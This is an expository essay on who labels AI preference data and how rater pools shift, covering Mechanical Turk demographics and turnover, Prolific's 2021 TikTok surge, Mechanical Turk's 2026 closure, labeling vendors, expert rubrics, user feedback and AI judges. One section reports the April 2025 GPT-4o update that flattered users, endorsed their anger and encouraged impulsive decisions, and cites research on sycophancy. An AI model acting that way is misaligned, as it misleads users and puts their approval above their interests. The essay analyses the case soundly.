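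Ranges this wide rarely settle anything. It is more useful to ask how different the people who didn't reply would have to be for a finding to be wrong. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that their workers were slightly more likely to be White than Americans in general (75.8% in the Census figures they used) and about twice as likely to have a degree (32.9%). For all 324 workers to match the Census on ethnicity, about 73% of the 209 who skipped the survey would have to be White, compared with 82% of those who answered. That difference is quite believable, so the ethnic gap may not exist. To match on education, only 16% of the non-respondents could have degrees, compared with 64% of the respondents. That is much harder to believe, so the education gap is probably real.

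Developers can inexpensively check how raters who answered the survey differ from those who didn't, because work and payment records usually show every rater's start date, country and number of labels. Paying raters for the time the survey takes should raise the response rate. The published table should group raters whose details are still missing in a row marked "unknown", with their share of the labels.

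### Documentation templates

Researchers have designed standard forms for recording how people made a dataset. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites two of the best known: data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman introduced for language data in 2018, and datasheets, from Timnit Gebru and colleagues. That paper was an early version of *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a template specifically for datasets that crowdworkers label.

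The template covers a dataset from task design to release. The developer explains whether it sought out or screened out certain perspectives, whether it chose raters by demographic traits, and whether the pool includes the communities that a model trained on the data would affect. It also gives any aggregate statistics it has on the raters. Later questions cover pay, the platform, patterns of disagreement, how individual answers became final labels, and whether raters can withdraw their data. To answer honestly, a developer has to connect its choice of raters to the dataset's intended use, which a table of percentages does not require.

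The template leaves out too much for monitoring a rater pool, though. It has no questions about how many people answered the demographic survey, how the labels were spread among raters, or when raters joined and left. A developer could complete every field with headcounts from a third of its workforce. To monitor a pool that produces preference data, a developer would also need to record the dates of each batch, the number of raters, the effective number of raters, each group's share of the labels, and the share from raters of unknown background. Apart from the dates, the entry for the pool of 100 described earlier would read: 100 raters, effective number 31, 80% of labels from group A, 20% from group B, none from raters of unknown background.

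*CrowdWorkSheets* warns that publishing all this can expose people. The InstructGPT survey had one Zimbabwean respondent in a pool of about 40 people who shared a chat room. The published tables report each trait separately, so they reveal little about that person beyond nationality. A table that broke down age, gender and education by nationality would have let colleagues look up all three for that person. Developers can publish one trait at a time, merge very small categories, and let outside auditors examine the linked records under a confidentiality agreement.

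## Who works on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and how fast they change

A census of raters shows who labeled one dataset, but the next batch may come from different kinds of people if the source of raters changes. Developers have often used marketplaces, which are open platforms where people choose tasks one at a time. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied nearly all the workers for Anthropic's red-teaming project, closed in September 2026. Prolific, a London company that recruits people for studies, is one of the remaining marketplaces, and some of its participants evaluate AI models.

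Workers join and leave a marketplace without telling the developers who use it. Nearly all of a pool's members can change while its composition stays the same, if the newcomers resemble the people who left.

### A survey every 15 minutes

Amazon did not publish figures on how the Mechanical Turk workforce was changing, so Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) collected their own for *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. From March 26, 2015 to July 31, 2017, they posted a short survey on the platform every 15 minutes. Each posting was open to one worker, took about 30 seconds and paid 5 cents, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. They received 84,511 replies from 39,461 workers. Posting around the clock mattered because a survey launched once reaches only the people looking for work at that hour.

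About 75% of Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States, 16% in India and 1.1% in Canada, the next largest group. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2022) suggests that Amazon's payment rules are the likely reason. Before 2019, Amazon sent money only to workers in the US and India and gave everyone else gift cards. It then began paying dollars in 25 more countries, but only to workers with a US bank account, and the mix of countries barely changed.

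Women made up 55% of the American workers but a minority in most other countries. About 60% of workers were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age American adults. The American workers' median household income was around $47,000, compared with around $57,000 nationally. In a separate survey, Pew Research Center found that 77% of American workers on the platform were white, compared with 65% of all employed adults.

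The 16% figure for India is too high because Indian workers were more willing than others to take the survey. Their odds of taking part were 1.46 times as high, which Difallah and colleagues could estimate because the same people could answer month after month. The corrected Indian share is about 10–14%. Gender, income and household size had no detectable effect on willingness. A one-off survey, such as the one for InstructGPT, doesn't allow this correction because nobody has a second chance to reply.

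These percentages count people, with each worker able to reply only once a month, so they are not shares of labels.

### Estimating how many workers there are

Most workers never answered the survey. To estimate how many there were, Difallah and colleagues borrowed a method called capture-recapture from ecology. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch another 100 and find marks on 10. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, then the 100 marked fish should be about a tenth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000. In general, with n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both:

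estimated population = n₁ × n₂ / m

In April 2015, 2,812 workers took the survey. In June, 2,828 did, including 593 who had also taken it in April. The formula gives 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or about 13,410 workers.

That figure is far too low, because the formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to reply. Here is an invented platform with 1,000 workers, 100 of whom take almost any task they see:

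| | Workers | Chance of replying each month | Replies in month 1 | Replies in month 2 | Replies in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent workers | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Occasional workers | 900 | 5% | 45 | 45 | 2 |
| Whole platform | 1,000 | | 125 | 125 | 66 |

The estimate is 125 × 125 / 66, or about 237, less than a quarter of the true number. It is too low because the frequent workers turn up in both months, which increases the overlap. If all 1,000 workers had a 12.5% chance of replying each month, the overlap would be about 16 and the estimate close to 1,000.

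The size of the error depends on how much workers vary in their willingness to reply. If a is a worker's chance of replying, the simple formula gives the true population divided by 1 + variance(a) / mean(a)². On the invented platform, the mean is 0.125 and the variance about 0.051, so the divisor is about 4.2. Difallah and colleagues show that for a lopsided distribution like the one on Mechanical Turk, the divisor can reach 20.

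Difallah and colleagues therefore counted the months, out of 28, in which each worker had replied. If all workers had been equally willing to reply, most would have replied in about seven months. Far more workers than this would predict replied just once, and a small group replied almost every month. A curve fitted to these counts implied that 78% of workers would never reply in 28 months. The 39,461 workers they had seen would then be the other 22%, giving a total of about 178,800.

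This total includes an estimate of people nobody observed, and that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Another method put the total at 125,000 to 130,000, and a third gave a minimum of 97,579, so "at least 100,000" is a safer summary than the larger figure. The total also counts everyone available over 28 months, not just those available on a single day. The curve ignores departures, so it treats a worker who left after two months like one who stayed but rarely replied.

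Difallah and colleagues also multiply the total by the average chance of replying within a month and get about 2,450. This is better read as the monthly turnout for their 5-cent survey than as the number of workers available at any given time, which is how they describe it. It is close to the number who replied in April 2015. Moss (2021), in *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures*, reports that CloudResearch, a research company that ran studies on Mechanical Turk for its customers, saw an average of 27,824 active American workers a month from 2016 to 2020.

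### How quickly workers leave

The simple formula also assumes that nobody leaves between the two catches. Difallah and colleagues could see that workers were leaving, because the overlap between two months of replies shrank as the months got further apart. They estimated the rate of departure from this shrinkage, assuming that every worker has the same chance of leaving on any day. The share still on the platform then halves over a fixed period, the half-life:

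share remaining after t months = 2^(−t / half-life)

They estimated a half-life of 404 days, which they summarize as 12 to 18 months. If the half-life is 15 months, the middle of that range, 57% of the original workers remain after a year.

| Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 404 days | 53% | 29% | 8% |
| 15 months | 57% | 33% | 11% |
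| 18 months | 63% | 40% | 16% |

The half-life assumes that workers leave at a constant rate, which is convenient but probably wrong for individuals. Frequent workers make up most of the overlap between samples, so the half-life mostly describes them. If occasional workers leave sooner, turnover among everyone who ever signs up is faster than the table shows. Frequent workers matter more to a developer because they supply most of the labels.

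Turnover shifts the labels only if it changes the mix of raters. In the running example, group A prefers X 70% of the time and group B 40%. Suppose the pool starts half A and half B, has a half-life of 15 months and stays the same size, and both groups are equally active and equally likely to leave. If half the newcomers are from A, the pooled preference for X stays at 55%. If 80% are from A, A's share of the pool rises to about 63% after one year and 70% after two. The pooled preference for X then rises to 59% and 61%, even though no individual rater's preferences have changed.

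### Changes by the hour and by platform rule

The mix of workers can also change within a day. Difallah and colleagues found that Americans made up about 45% of workers at 10:00 UTC, when it is early morning on the US East Coast and afternoon in India. At midnight UTC the American share was about 90%. They found no other regular cycle, such as a difference between weekdays and weekends.

If group A were the Americans and group B everyone else, a batch of labels collected around 10:00 would show a 53.5% preference for X, and one collected around midnight would show 67%. A developer who launched last month's batch in the evening and this month's in the morning could easily mistake the difference for drift. A simple fix is to spread collection over different times of the day and week, as Posch and colleagues did when they surveyed workers on the marketplace CrowdFlower, or to set a quota for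 each country.

The effects of changes to a platform's rules can last longer. Around May 2016, the American share of Mechanical Turk workers dropped sharply while the Canadian, British and other foreign shares rose. Difallah and colleagues believe Amazon had reversed a 2012 policy that restricted sign-ups from abroad. The timing fits, but they inferred the reversal from the data rather than from an announcement. Over the following year, the foreign share slowly fell back toward its April 2016 level. A developer who compared only April 2016 with mid-2017 would have missed most of the movement.

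Platforms also remove people. Computer Weekly reported that 305 Mechanical Turk workers told the advocacy group Turkopticon they had lost access to their accounts in a wave of suspensions. That is a small number compared with the whole workforce, but it could matter a great deal for a single dataset if the suspended workers included some of its most active raters.

### Why the averages stayed steady

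Moss describes "remarkable stability" in the overall demographics of American Mechanical Turk workers from 2016 to 2020, including during the pandemic, even though an average of 5,906 new American workers joined every month. That is about a fifth of the number active in a typical month. Moss did find some gradual changes. The white share fell, the share aged 18 to 24 grew, and slightly more workers identified as Republican.

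This is good evidence that newcomers mostly resembled the people they joined. But it covers only Americans who took studies through CloudResearch, so it can't show whether the balance between countries changed. Posch and colleagues found that CrowdFlower's workforce was largely stable in ten countries over eight months, but their data can't show this either, because they asked for 900 replies per country each time, which fixed each country's share of the sample in advance.

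Steady averages can also hide changes among individual workers. Jacques and Kristensson (2019), in *Crowdworker Economics in the Gig Economy*, surveyed about 3,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk in each of four winters. Between the last two surveys, in 2016–17 and 2017–18, the share with no other paid work fell only slightly, from 32% to 30%. But among the 420 people who answered both, it fell from 34% to 25%. The overall share stayed nearly steady because about 31% of those who answered only the later survey had no other paid work.

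The pool's average makeup also changed over a longer period. Jacques and Kristensson asked about work in the same way from the winter of 2013–14 onward, and the share of workers without other work fell from 39% that winter to 30% four years later. Most surveys of raters record age and gender, which would not have revealed this change. It is unknown whether the change affects labels, but people who depend on the platform for their living may work faster or accept tasks that others would refuse.

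### Who can join Prolific

Prolific has grown quickly. In its April product update, it reported more than 245,000 active participants, meaning people who had taken part in a study in the previous 90 days (Osbourne, 2026, *What's New*). In a later update, it reported more than 350,000. At least 30% of the people in the newer count were therefore not active in April, though some may be returning members.

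The growth was also uneven. Prolific's *What's New* from about May 2026 reports that its pool in Brazil had grown more than sixfold, with large gains in Spain, France and the United States. The US and UK have been its biggest pools, but a developer who sets no country filter can't assume that this month's raters will come from the same places as last spring's. Prolific has a tool that estimates how many active participants match a set of filters, and a developer could save its estimates with each batch to keep a rough record of the available pool.

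People mostly hear about Prolific from friends or on social media, according to the company's guidance for researchers. Participants must be at least 18 and usually live in a supported country. Most supported countries belong to the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy countries, but Prolific has added others, including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The list in Prolific's help pages does not include India, which supplied the second-largest group of workers on Mechanical Turk. Prolific checks applicants' identity documents against the birth date, country and gender they gave at sign-up, according to its *Verification and Onboarding Guide*.

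Prolific explains in *What is the sign-up waitlist?* that it invites applicants from a waitlist according to which demographics and expertise researchers currently need, rather than in order of sign-up, so some people wait hours and others months. This gives Prolific more control over the pool's composition than open sign-up would, but it also means that the composition changes with customer demand. Osbourne reports that the number of verified experts grew by 50% in a quarter, with the biggest increases in finance, law and languages.

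AI developers may draw on only a small part of the pool. Osbourne counts more than 13,000 participants who have passed Prolific's assessment for evaluating AI, about 5% of active participants. A developer who restricts a task to them needs demographics for that group rather than for the whole platform.

### The TikTok surge of 2021

In July 2021, a teenager posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn money, which drew more than 4 million views. In Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Charalambides (2021) says the video brought in about 30,000 new participants, most of them women in their twenties. As the newcomers began taking part in studies over the following weeks, young women's share of the platform's responses rose.

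Some samples became very lopsided. The researcher Sebastian Deri, quoted in Futurism, found that 91% of respondents in a 300-person study were women and 7% were men, although the study had no unusual restrictions on who could take part.

According to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), the video disrupted about a third of the studies active during the surge, though Prolific expected that researchers could salvage the vast majority. A rater pool could have changed just as abruptly. If women preferred option X 70% of the time and men 40%, labels from a sample like Deri's would have shown an overall preference for X of about 68%, compared with 55% from an even split.

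Until then, Prolific had not balanced the demographics of its studies and had left researchers to set their own filters. Charalambides apologized and listed several changes:

- Prolific credited its fees for studies since July 24 in which fewer than 25% of participants had described themselves as male.
- It temporarily stopped charging for samples that match the demographics of the UK or US.
- It added a filter for the date a participant joined, so that researchers could leave out the newcomers.
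- It promised to watch for sudden waves of sign-ups and to build a tool for balancing samples.

A study with 70% women and 30% men would not have qualified for credits, although it was 20 points away from an even split. The other measures have lasted better. Prolific later made quota samples and representative samples free, and its current waitlist lets it hold back applicants when many similar people sign up at once.

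Balancing on gender would not have undone the surge completely, because many of the women in the sample would still have been young newcomers from TikTok instead of the women who had used Prolific before. Leaving out everyone who joined after the video avoids that problem, but Charalambides warned researchers that the remaining participants gain experience with every study. The filter suits a developer who needs to finish a batch with the same raters, but over several years it would leave an aging and shrinking pool.

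### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, and told existing users that the change would not affect them. On August 25, it announced that the whole service would close. Kauffman (2026), a former worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only some users saw the banner on the site and that many heard the news from one another. Amazon sent an email on August 27. The service closed permanently on September 30, about five weeks after the announcement.

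Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an internal assessment. A Turkopticon organizer quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) says the platform had been declining for years as Amazon invested less and workers moved to competitors. Some of the workers who stayed were using AI to do their tasks. The Next Web also reports that the often-quoted figure of 500,000 workers comes from Amazon's documentation, and that Amazon has not disclosed how many were still active.

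The closure also affected two other Amazon services for labeling data and reviewing model outputs, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI. Their customers can no longer send work to Mechanical Turk workers, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Amazon had named no official replacement by late August, when TechRepublic published *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

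Nobody can now draw a new sample from the population that labeled datasets such as Anthropic's early red-teaming data. A developer that wants to know whether raters today would judge those old outputs differently can give them to people on Prolific, but these raters will differ from the original ones in country, pay, the checks they passed and when they did the labeling. Any of these could explain a difference in the labels. Matching the new raters to the old ones on age, gender and education would help only if the developer had recorded those traits, and it still wouldn't account for whatever led people to choose one platform over the other.

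If the half-life of about 15 months from 2015–17 still held, only 11% of the workers present in September 2022 would have remained four years later, so developers could not have reached most of them anyway. But developers lost the chance to recruit new people through the same channel, which had kept the American workforce's overall demographics fairly steady as individual workers left and others joined.

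Developers also cannot use account numbers to find former workers on a new platform. CloudResearch's *MTurk Is Shutting Down. Migrate to Connect AI* (2026), an advertisement for a competing service, advises customers to save their results, worker IDs and payment records but says that no platform can take over the workers' identities. The saved IDs still show which labels in old datasets came from the same person, so a developer can work out the effective number of raters or check whether a few people produced a surprising result. Transaction histories stay available until January 28, 2027.

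A developer that depends on one marketplace can prepare for the next closure by sending part of each batch to a second source. If raters from both sources label the same outputs under the same instructions during the same weeks, the gap between their labels shows how much a switch would change the data. An anchor set, a fixed group of comparisons that raters relabel at intervals, suits this comparison. Both sources have to be open when it is done, and Mechanical Turk users had 36 days to do it after the announcement.

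## Outsourcing vendors, expert contractors, users and AI judges

On a marketplace, the developer sets the filters for who can take a task. Many developers instead buy labels from vendors, companies that recruit and manage raters for them. The vendor decides whom to hire, where and for how long, so two batches of labels can come from different people even if the developer has changed nothing.

Vendors differ in whom they hire as raters and on what terms. Sama employed staff in offices in Nairobi. Outlier, owned by Scale AI, hires independent contractors and pays them by the task. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, employs some directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Surge AI and Mercor advertise people with professional qualifications. The Dutch research center SOMO counts almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI, and finds that Amazon, Google,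 Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries (Arends, 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*).

### Who works for vendors

Most of what outsiders know about these workers comes from surveys of volunteers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 people in the United States, run between April and July 2025 by the nonprofit TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors. The two groups tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. According to the survey form, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, it was open to adults who had held a data job for AI in the previous six months, including content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers.

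The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Among those who gave their gender, 52% were women and 39% men. Among those who gave their race, 80% were White, 10% Hispanic, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander and 8% Black. About a third had a disability, and some interviewees said they needed work they could do from home. Median pay was $15 an hour.

The White share is close to the 77% that Pew Research Center found among American workers on Mechanical Turk, but the survey can't show the makeup of the vendor workforce. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and workers with complaints had more reason to answer it. Google's contractors are probably overrepresented, because the union organizes them. The percentages are also shares of people, not of labels, and they combine raters of search results with raters of language models.

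The median respondent had been with their current employer for one year, and 21% had been there for more than three. If the workforce stayed the same size and everyone was equally likely to leave, the median time since joining would equal the half-life. The half-life would then be 12 months, at the short end of the range for Mechanical Turk, but only 12.5% of workers would have stayed beyond three years. The actual 21% suggests a mix of people who leave quickly and people who stay for years. Recent growth would shorten the median, since a vendor that has just doubled its staff has many new people even if nobody leaves.

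Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, surveyed 100 workers in 16 countries. They recruited everyone on Toloka, a marketplace for small tasks, and used its filters to keep any country from being overrepresented. Venezuelans made up 36% of the sample and Brazilians 24%. Women and men answered in equal numbers. The largest age group, 25 to 35, made up 40%, and 28% were between 18 and 25. About 31% had a bachelor's degree and 25% had vocational training.

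Williams and colleagues write that their sample does not represent Latin American crowdworkers. The other 14 countries had 40 respondents between them, or about three each, too few to describe any of them. The questionnaire was in Spanish and English, so Brazilians who read only Portuguese could not take part. Only 35% of respondents described data labeling as their main activity, and people who work in a vendor's office may be quite different from the respondents.

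In a larger European survey described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, many respondents were also highly educated but had trouble getting ordinary jobs, for instance because they were migrants or looked after relatives. The researcher Ter Hoeven and her team posted the short questionnaire as a microtask on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it.

A vendor's records can be wrong about where its raters live. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters joined a WhatsApp group whose organizer, using a Kenyan phone number, offered verified Outlier accounts from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Someone else in the group wanted a person in Spain to open an account for him. It is unknown how common such trades are, but if they are common, a developer's count of American raters includes people who have never lived in the United States.

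### Changes that happen in a day

A company can remove far more of its raters in one evening than ordinary turnover does in a month. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 people who trained its Grok chatbot. According to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), the team's Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just above 1,000 by evening. A workforce with a half-life of 15 months loses about 4.5% of its members in a month, and would take about nine months to lose a third of them.

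xAI was cutting "most generalist AI tutor positions" and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Before the cut, it had tested the tutors. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* lists science, coding, finance and medicine among the subjects, along with "personality and model behaviour". During early 2026 xAI recruited accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians, but in June it paused hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Bloomberg News' *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described a team with hundreds of experts that month. Specialists evidently took over from generalists, but their ages, countries and politics are unknown, as is the share of the labels they now supply.

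In March 2024, Scale's platform Remotasks cut off workers in several countries. Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, quotes an email telling Kenyan workers that the platform was leaving on March 8. Gold, citing an investigation by Rest of World, reported that Remotasks also cut off Nigeria and Pakistan that month and blocked new sign-ups in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland. A spokesperson attributed this to "enhanced security protocols". Okinyi (2024), a former Remotasks worker, writes in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* that thousands of accounts in African countries were closed.

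Nobody outside Scale knows who took over their work. It is unclear how much of it involved chatbots, since Remotasks workers also labeled laser scans for self-driving cars. If the raters in the closed countries were group B in the running example and supplied half of a developer's labels, the preference for X would rise from 55% to 70% in the next batch after they left.

A developer can also lose its raters by leaving their vendor. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, and rival developers no longer wanted to depend on it. Google had been Scale's largest customer, and Verdict reports that it accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million in revenue in 2024. Google had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (Ada Derana, 2025) reports that within days Google was planning to leave and talking to Scale's competitors.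 *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, although Scale had supplied only a small part of its data.

The vendors that gained business are partly known. The vendor Handshake claimed that demand from leading AI labs had tripled overnight, according to the newsletter Arpu. The head of another vendor, Labelbox, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue. It is not known whether the raters changed, since some of Scale's contractors may have signed up with its competitors and kept rating the same company's models. In the US survey, 55% of respondents had at least one other job, though not necessarily in rating.

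Mercor is an example of a vendor offering the same people similar work for lower pay. At its peak, its Musen project for Meta had about 5,000 people, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told the workers the project was over. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor then offered them a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. The number who accepted is unknown. People with better alternatives were probably more likely to refuse, so Nova's raters may have differed from Musen's as a group even if all of them had come from Musen.

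Smaller interruptions seem to be routine. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them (pseudonym Katya) joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. The project paused two days later, and within days a supervisor announced that it was canceled. Other workers said Mercor raised targets during a project, removed people who fell behind and hired replacements. That shifts a pool toward people who work fast.

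Personnel records may give the wrong date for a change in the rater pool. On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi because Meta had ended its contract. One of them told Arends that Meta had emptied the task queues in February, around midnight on the day a Swedish newspaper published an exposé of Meta's camera glasses. If the queues stayed empty, the labels from Nairobi stopped about two months before the workers lost their jobs. It is not known who does this work now.

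### Professionals who write scoring criteria

xAI's switch to specialists was part of a wider move. Training on general raters' preferences had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much professional work. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. A legal memo or a marketing plan has no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write one.

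The result is a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring answers to one request. According to 凤凰网's interviewees, a professional first writes a realistic request, often one that current models fail, then writes an ideal answer and lists what a good answer must contain. Other workers review the rubric or use it to score models' answers. On some projects, teams spend days creating the emails, calendars and financial forecasts of an imaginary company so that the requests resemble real office work.

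Scoring with a rubric looks more objective than asking which answer is better, but its author still makes choices. Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine, and two pharmacists agree on three criteria but give them different points:

| Criterion | Met by answer X | Met by answer Y | Points from first pharmacist | Points from second pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
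| Warns about the interaction | yes | yes | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the user to ask a professional | yes | no | 3 | 1 |
| Takes under 100 words | no | yes | 2 | 4 |

X beats Y by 8 to 7 with the first pharmacist's points, but Y wins by 9 to 6 with the second's. Everyone who applies a given rubric correctly will get the same result, so high agreement among scorers doesn't show whether the points were sensible. A rubric also affects more of the training than a rater's label, which counts for one comparison, because it determines the score of every answer a model gives to that request. Developers should therefore record who wrote the rubrics as well as who applied them.

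Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build general-purpose AI models, and passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July, according to the same summary.

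Vendors often quote the size of their databases, which are much larger than their rater pools. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If 30,000 of them are working, they make up about 0.6% of the network.

Advertised pay is far above the $15 median in the US survey. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 open roles, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering lawyers $400. Rates vary widely even within a field. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at another vendor, Volga Partners.

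These rates aren't a fair measure of how much raters' pay has risen. An advertisement counts once however many people are hired through it, while the 2025 survey recorded what people said they earned. Some of 凤凰网's interviewees turned off their timers and worked unpaid to meet deadlines. Katya's hourly rate fell by $8 from one project to a nearly identical later one.

General rating also continues. In her second job, Katya scored chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Musen's $21 an hour is also well below what specialists can earn.

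### How the shift may change the pool

No census of expert contractors has been published, so researchers have to infer how these contractors affect the pool's composition from the jobs on offer and from who takes them.

Education is the easiest characteristic to predict. More raters probably have postgraduate degrees, since many of the roles require one. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because nearly nine in ten of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey already had a university degree. The match between a rater's training and the task has probably changed more.

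The pool has probably become somewhat older, since doctors and lawyers rarely qualify before their mid-twenties and three quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35. But the hiring also reaches many people at the start of their careers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists new graduates with advanced degrees, laid-off professionals and underemployed writers among these workers. The pool may therefore have fewer raters under 25 but not many more over 50.

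Only 18% of the roles on AITraining.jobs are open to applicants worldwide. Together with the demand for people who know American law or accounting, this suggests that the rater pool is shifting toward the United States and other rich countries. Projects in languages other than English work against that shift, and job advertisements don't show how many raters come from each country.

The effect on the pool's political leaning is the least certain. Pew Research Center surveys have found that about six in ten American voters with a postgraduate degree lean Democratic, so a pool with more people at that level of education might move to the left. But a banker and a screenwriter with the same level of education may vote differently, and people who take temporary rating work aren't typical of their professions. The four early developer surveys also left out political leaning, so there is no baseline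 for comparison.

Expert contractors are well suited to checking facts, but a vendor may also ask its pharmacists whether a joke is offensive or whether an answer about immigration is fair. The labels will then reflect the opinions of a narrow group.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down from users

Users can also supply ratings for free, for example through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. These ratings come from people with real problems to solve, and if the target population is the user base, they seem to avoid the need to recruit a sample.

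But the users who click aren't a random sample of all users. If groups A and B each make up half of the users, and A's members click four times as often as B's, A supplies 80% of the feedback. The developer usually knows little about who clicked, and the mix changes whenever the product gains users in a new country. Users also rate answers without following instructions, so they may click thumbs down because an answer was wrong or because it was right but unwelcome.

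In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

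A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Let X be a flattering answer and Y a candid one. Suppose hired raters choose X 40% of the time, which gives a reward gap of −0.41, and users favor it 70% of the time, which gives 0.85. If the user signal has weight w, the combined gap is:

combined gap = (1 − w) × (−0.41) + w × 0.85

With a weight of 20% on users, the gap is −0.16 and training still favors the candid answer. At 50%, the gap is 0.22 and training favors flattery. The sign changes at about 33%, even though raters and users think the same as before. These figures are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights.

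OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment, so its account does not prove that user feedback caused the problem. Hired raters can also favor flattering answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's existing views.

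OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was not an independent check, because the model had been trained on the same kind of approval.

### AI judges and the people behind them

An AI judge can label far more outputs than people can, at a fraction of the cost, and has no staff turnover. Developers rarely publish what share of their labels come from judges. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described an early system in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a model write two replies to a harmful request, then showed a second model, the judge, one of 16 written principles and asked which reply was less harmful. The judge's probability for each reply became the training label.

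They trained a preference model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm, plus 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. On harm, the effective number of raters was one. Even over the whole dataset it was at most about three, because a single judge supplied 57% of the labels. More labels from that judge would not have averaged out any consistent error in how it assessed harm.

Human raters still influence such a system. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before choosing, they used a model that Anthropic had already trained on people's preferences about helpfulness. Crowdworkers, many of them from Mechanical Turk, supplied those preferences and so helped shape the judge. Developers also use existing models to write training examples for new ones, so those early raters may still influence current models even though Mechanical Turk closed in September. Nobody has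 measured the size of that influence.

Earlier raters also matter when developers choose a judge by how often it agrees with human labels. Suppose a pool of raters prefers X 55% of the time. A judge that always chooses X will agree with a random rater 55% of the time, while one that chooses X at random in 55% of cases will agree only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), although its labels reproduce the pool's preference exactly. Selecting for agreement therefore favors the judge that never gives the minority's answer. Training on the judge's probabilities, as Bai and colleagues did, can preserve some of the split if those probabilities match how people divide.

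Rubrics give professionals a similar influence over AI judges. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria, an average of about 185 each. A model then checks answers against the criteria, so the physicians' priorities determine the score even though none of them sees the answers. The same arrangement works for training. If a judge and a rubric replace a thousand raters, the few dozen people who wrote the rubric may have most of the influence.

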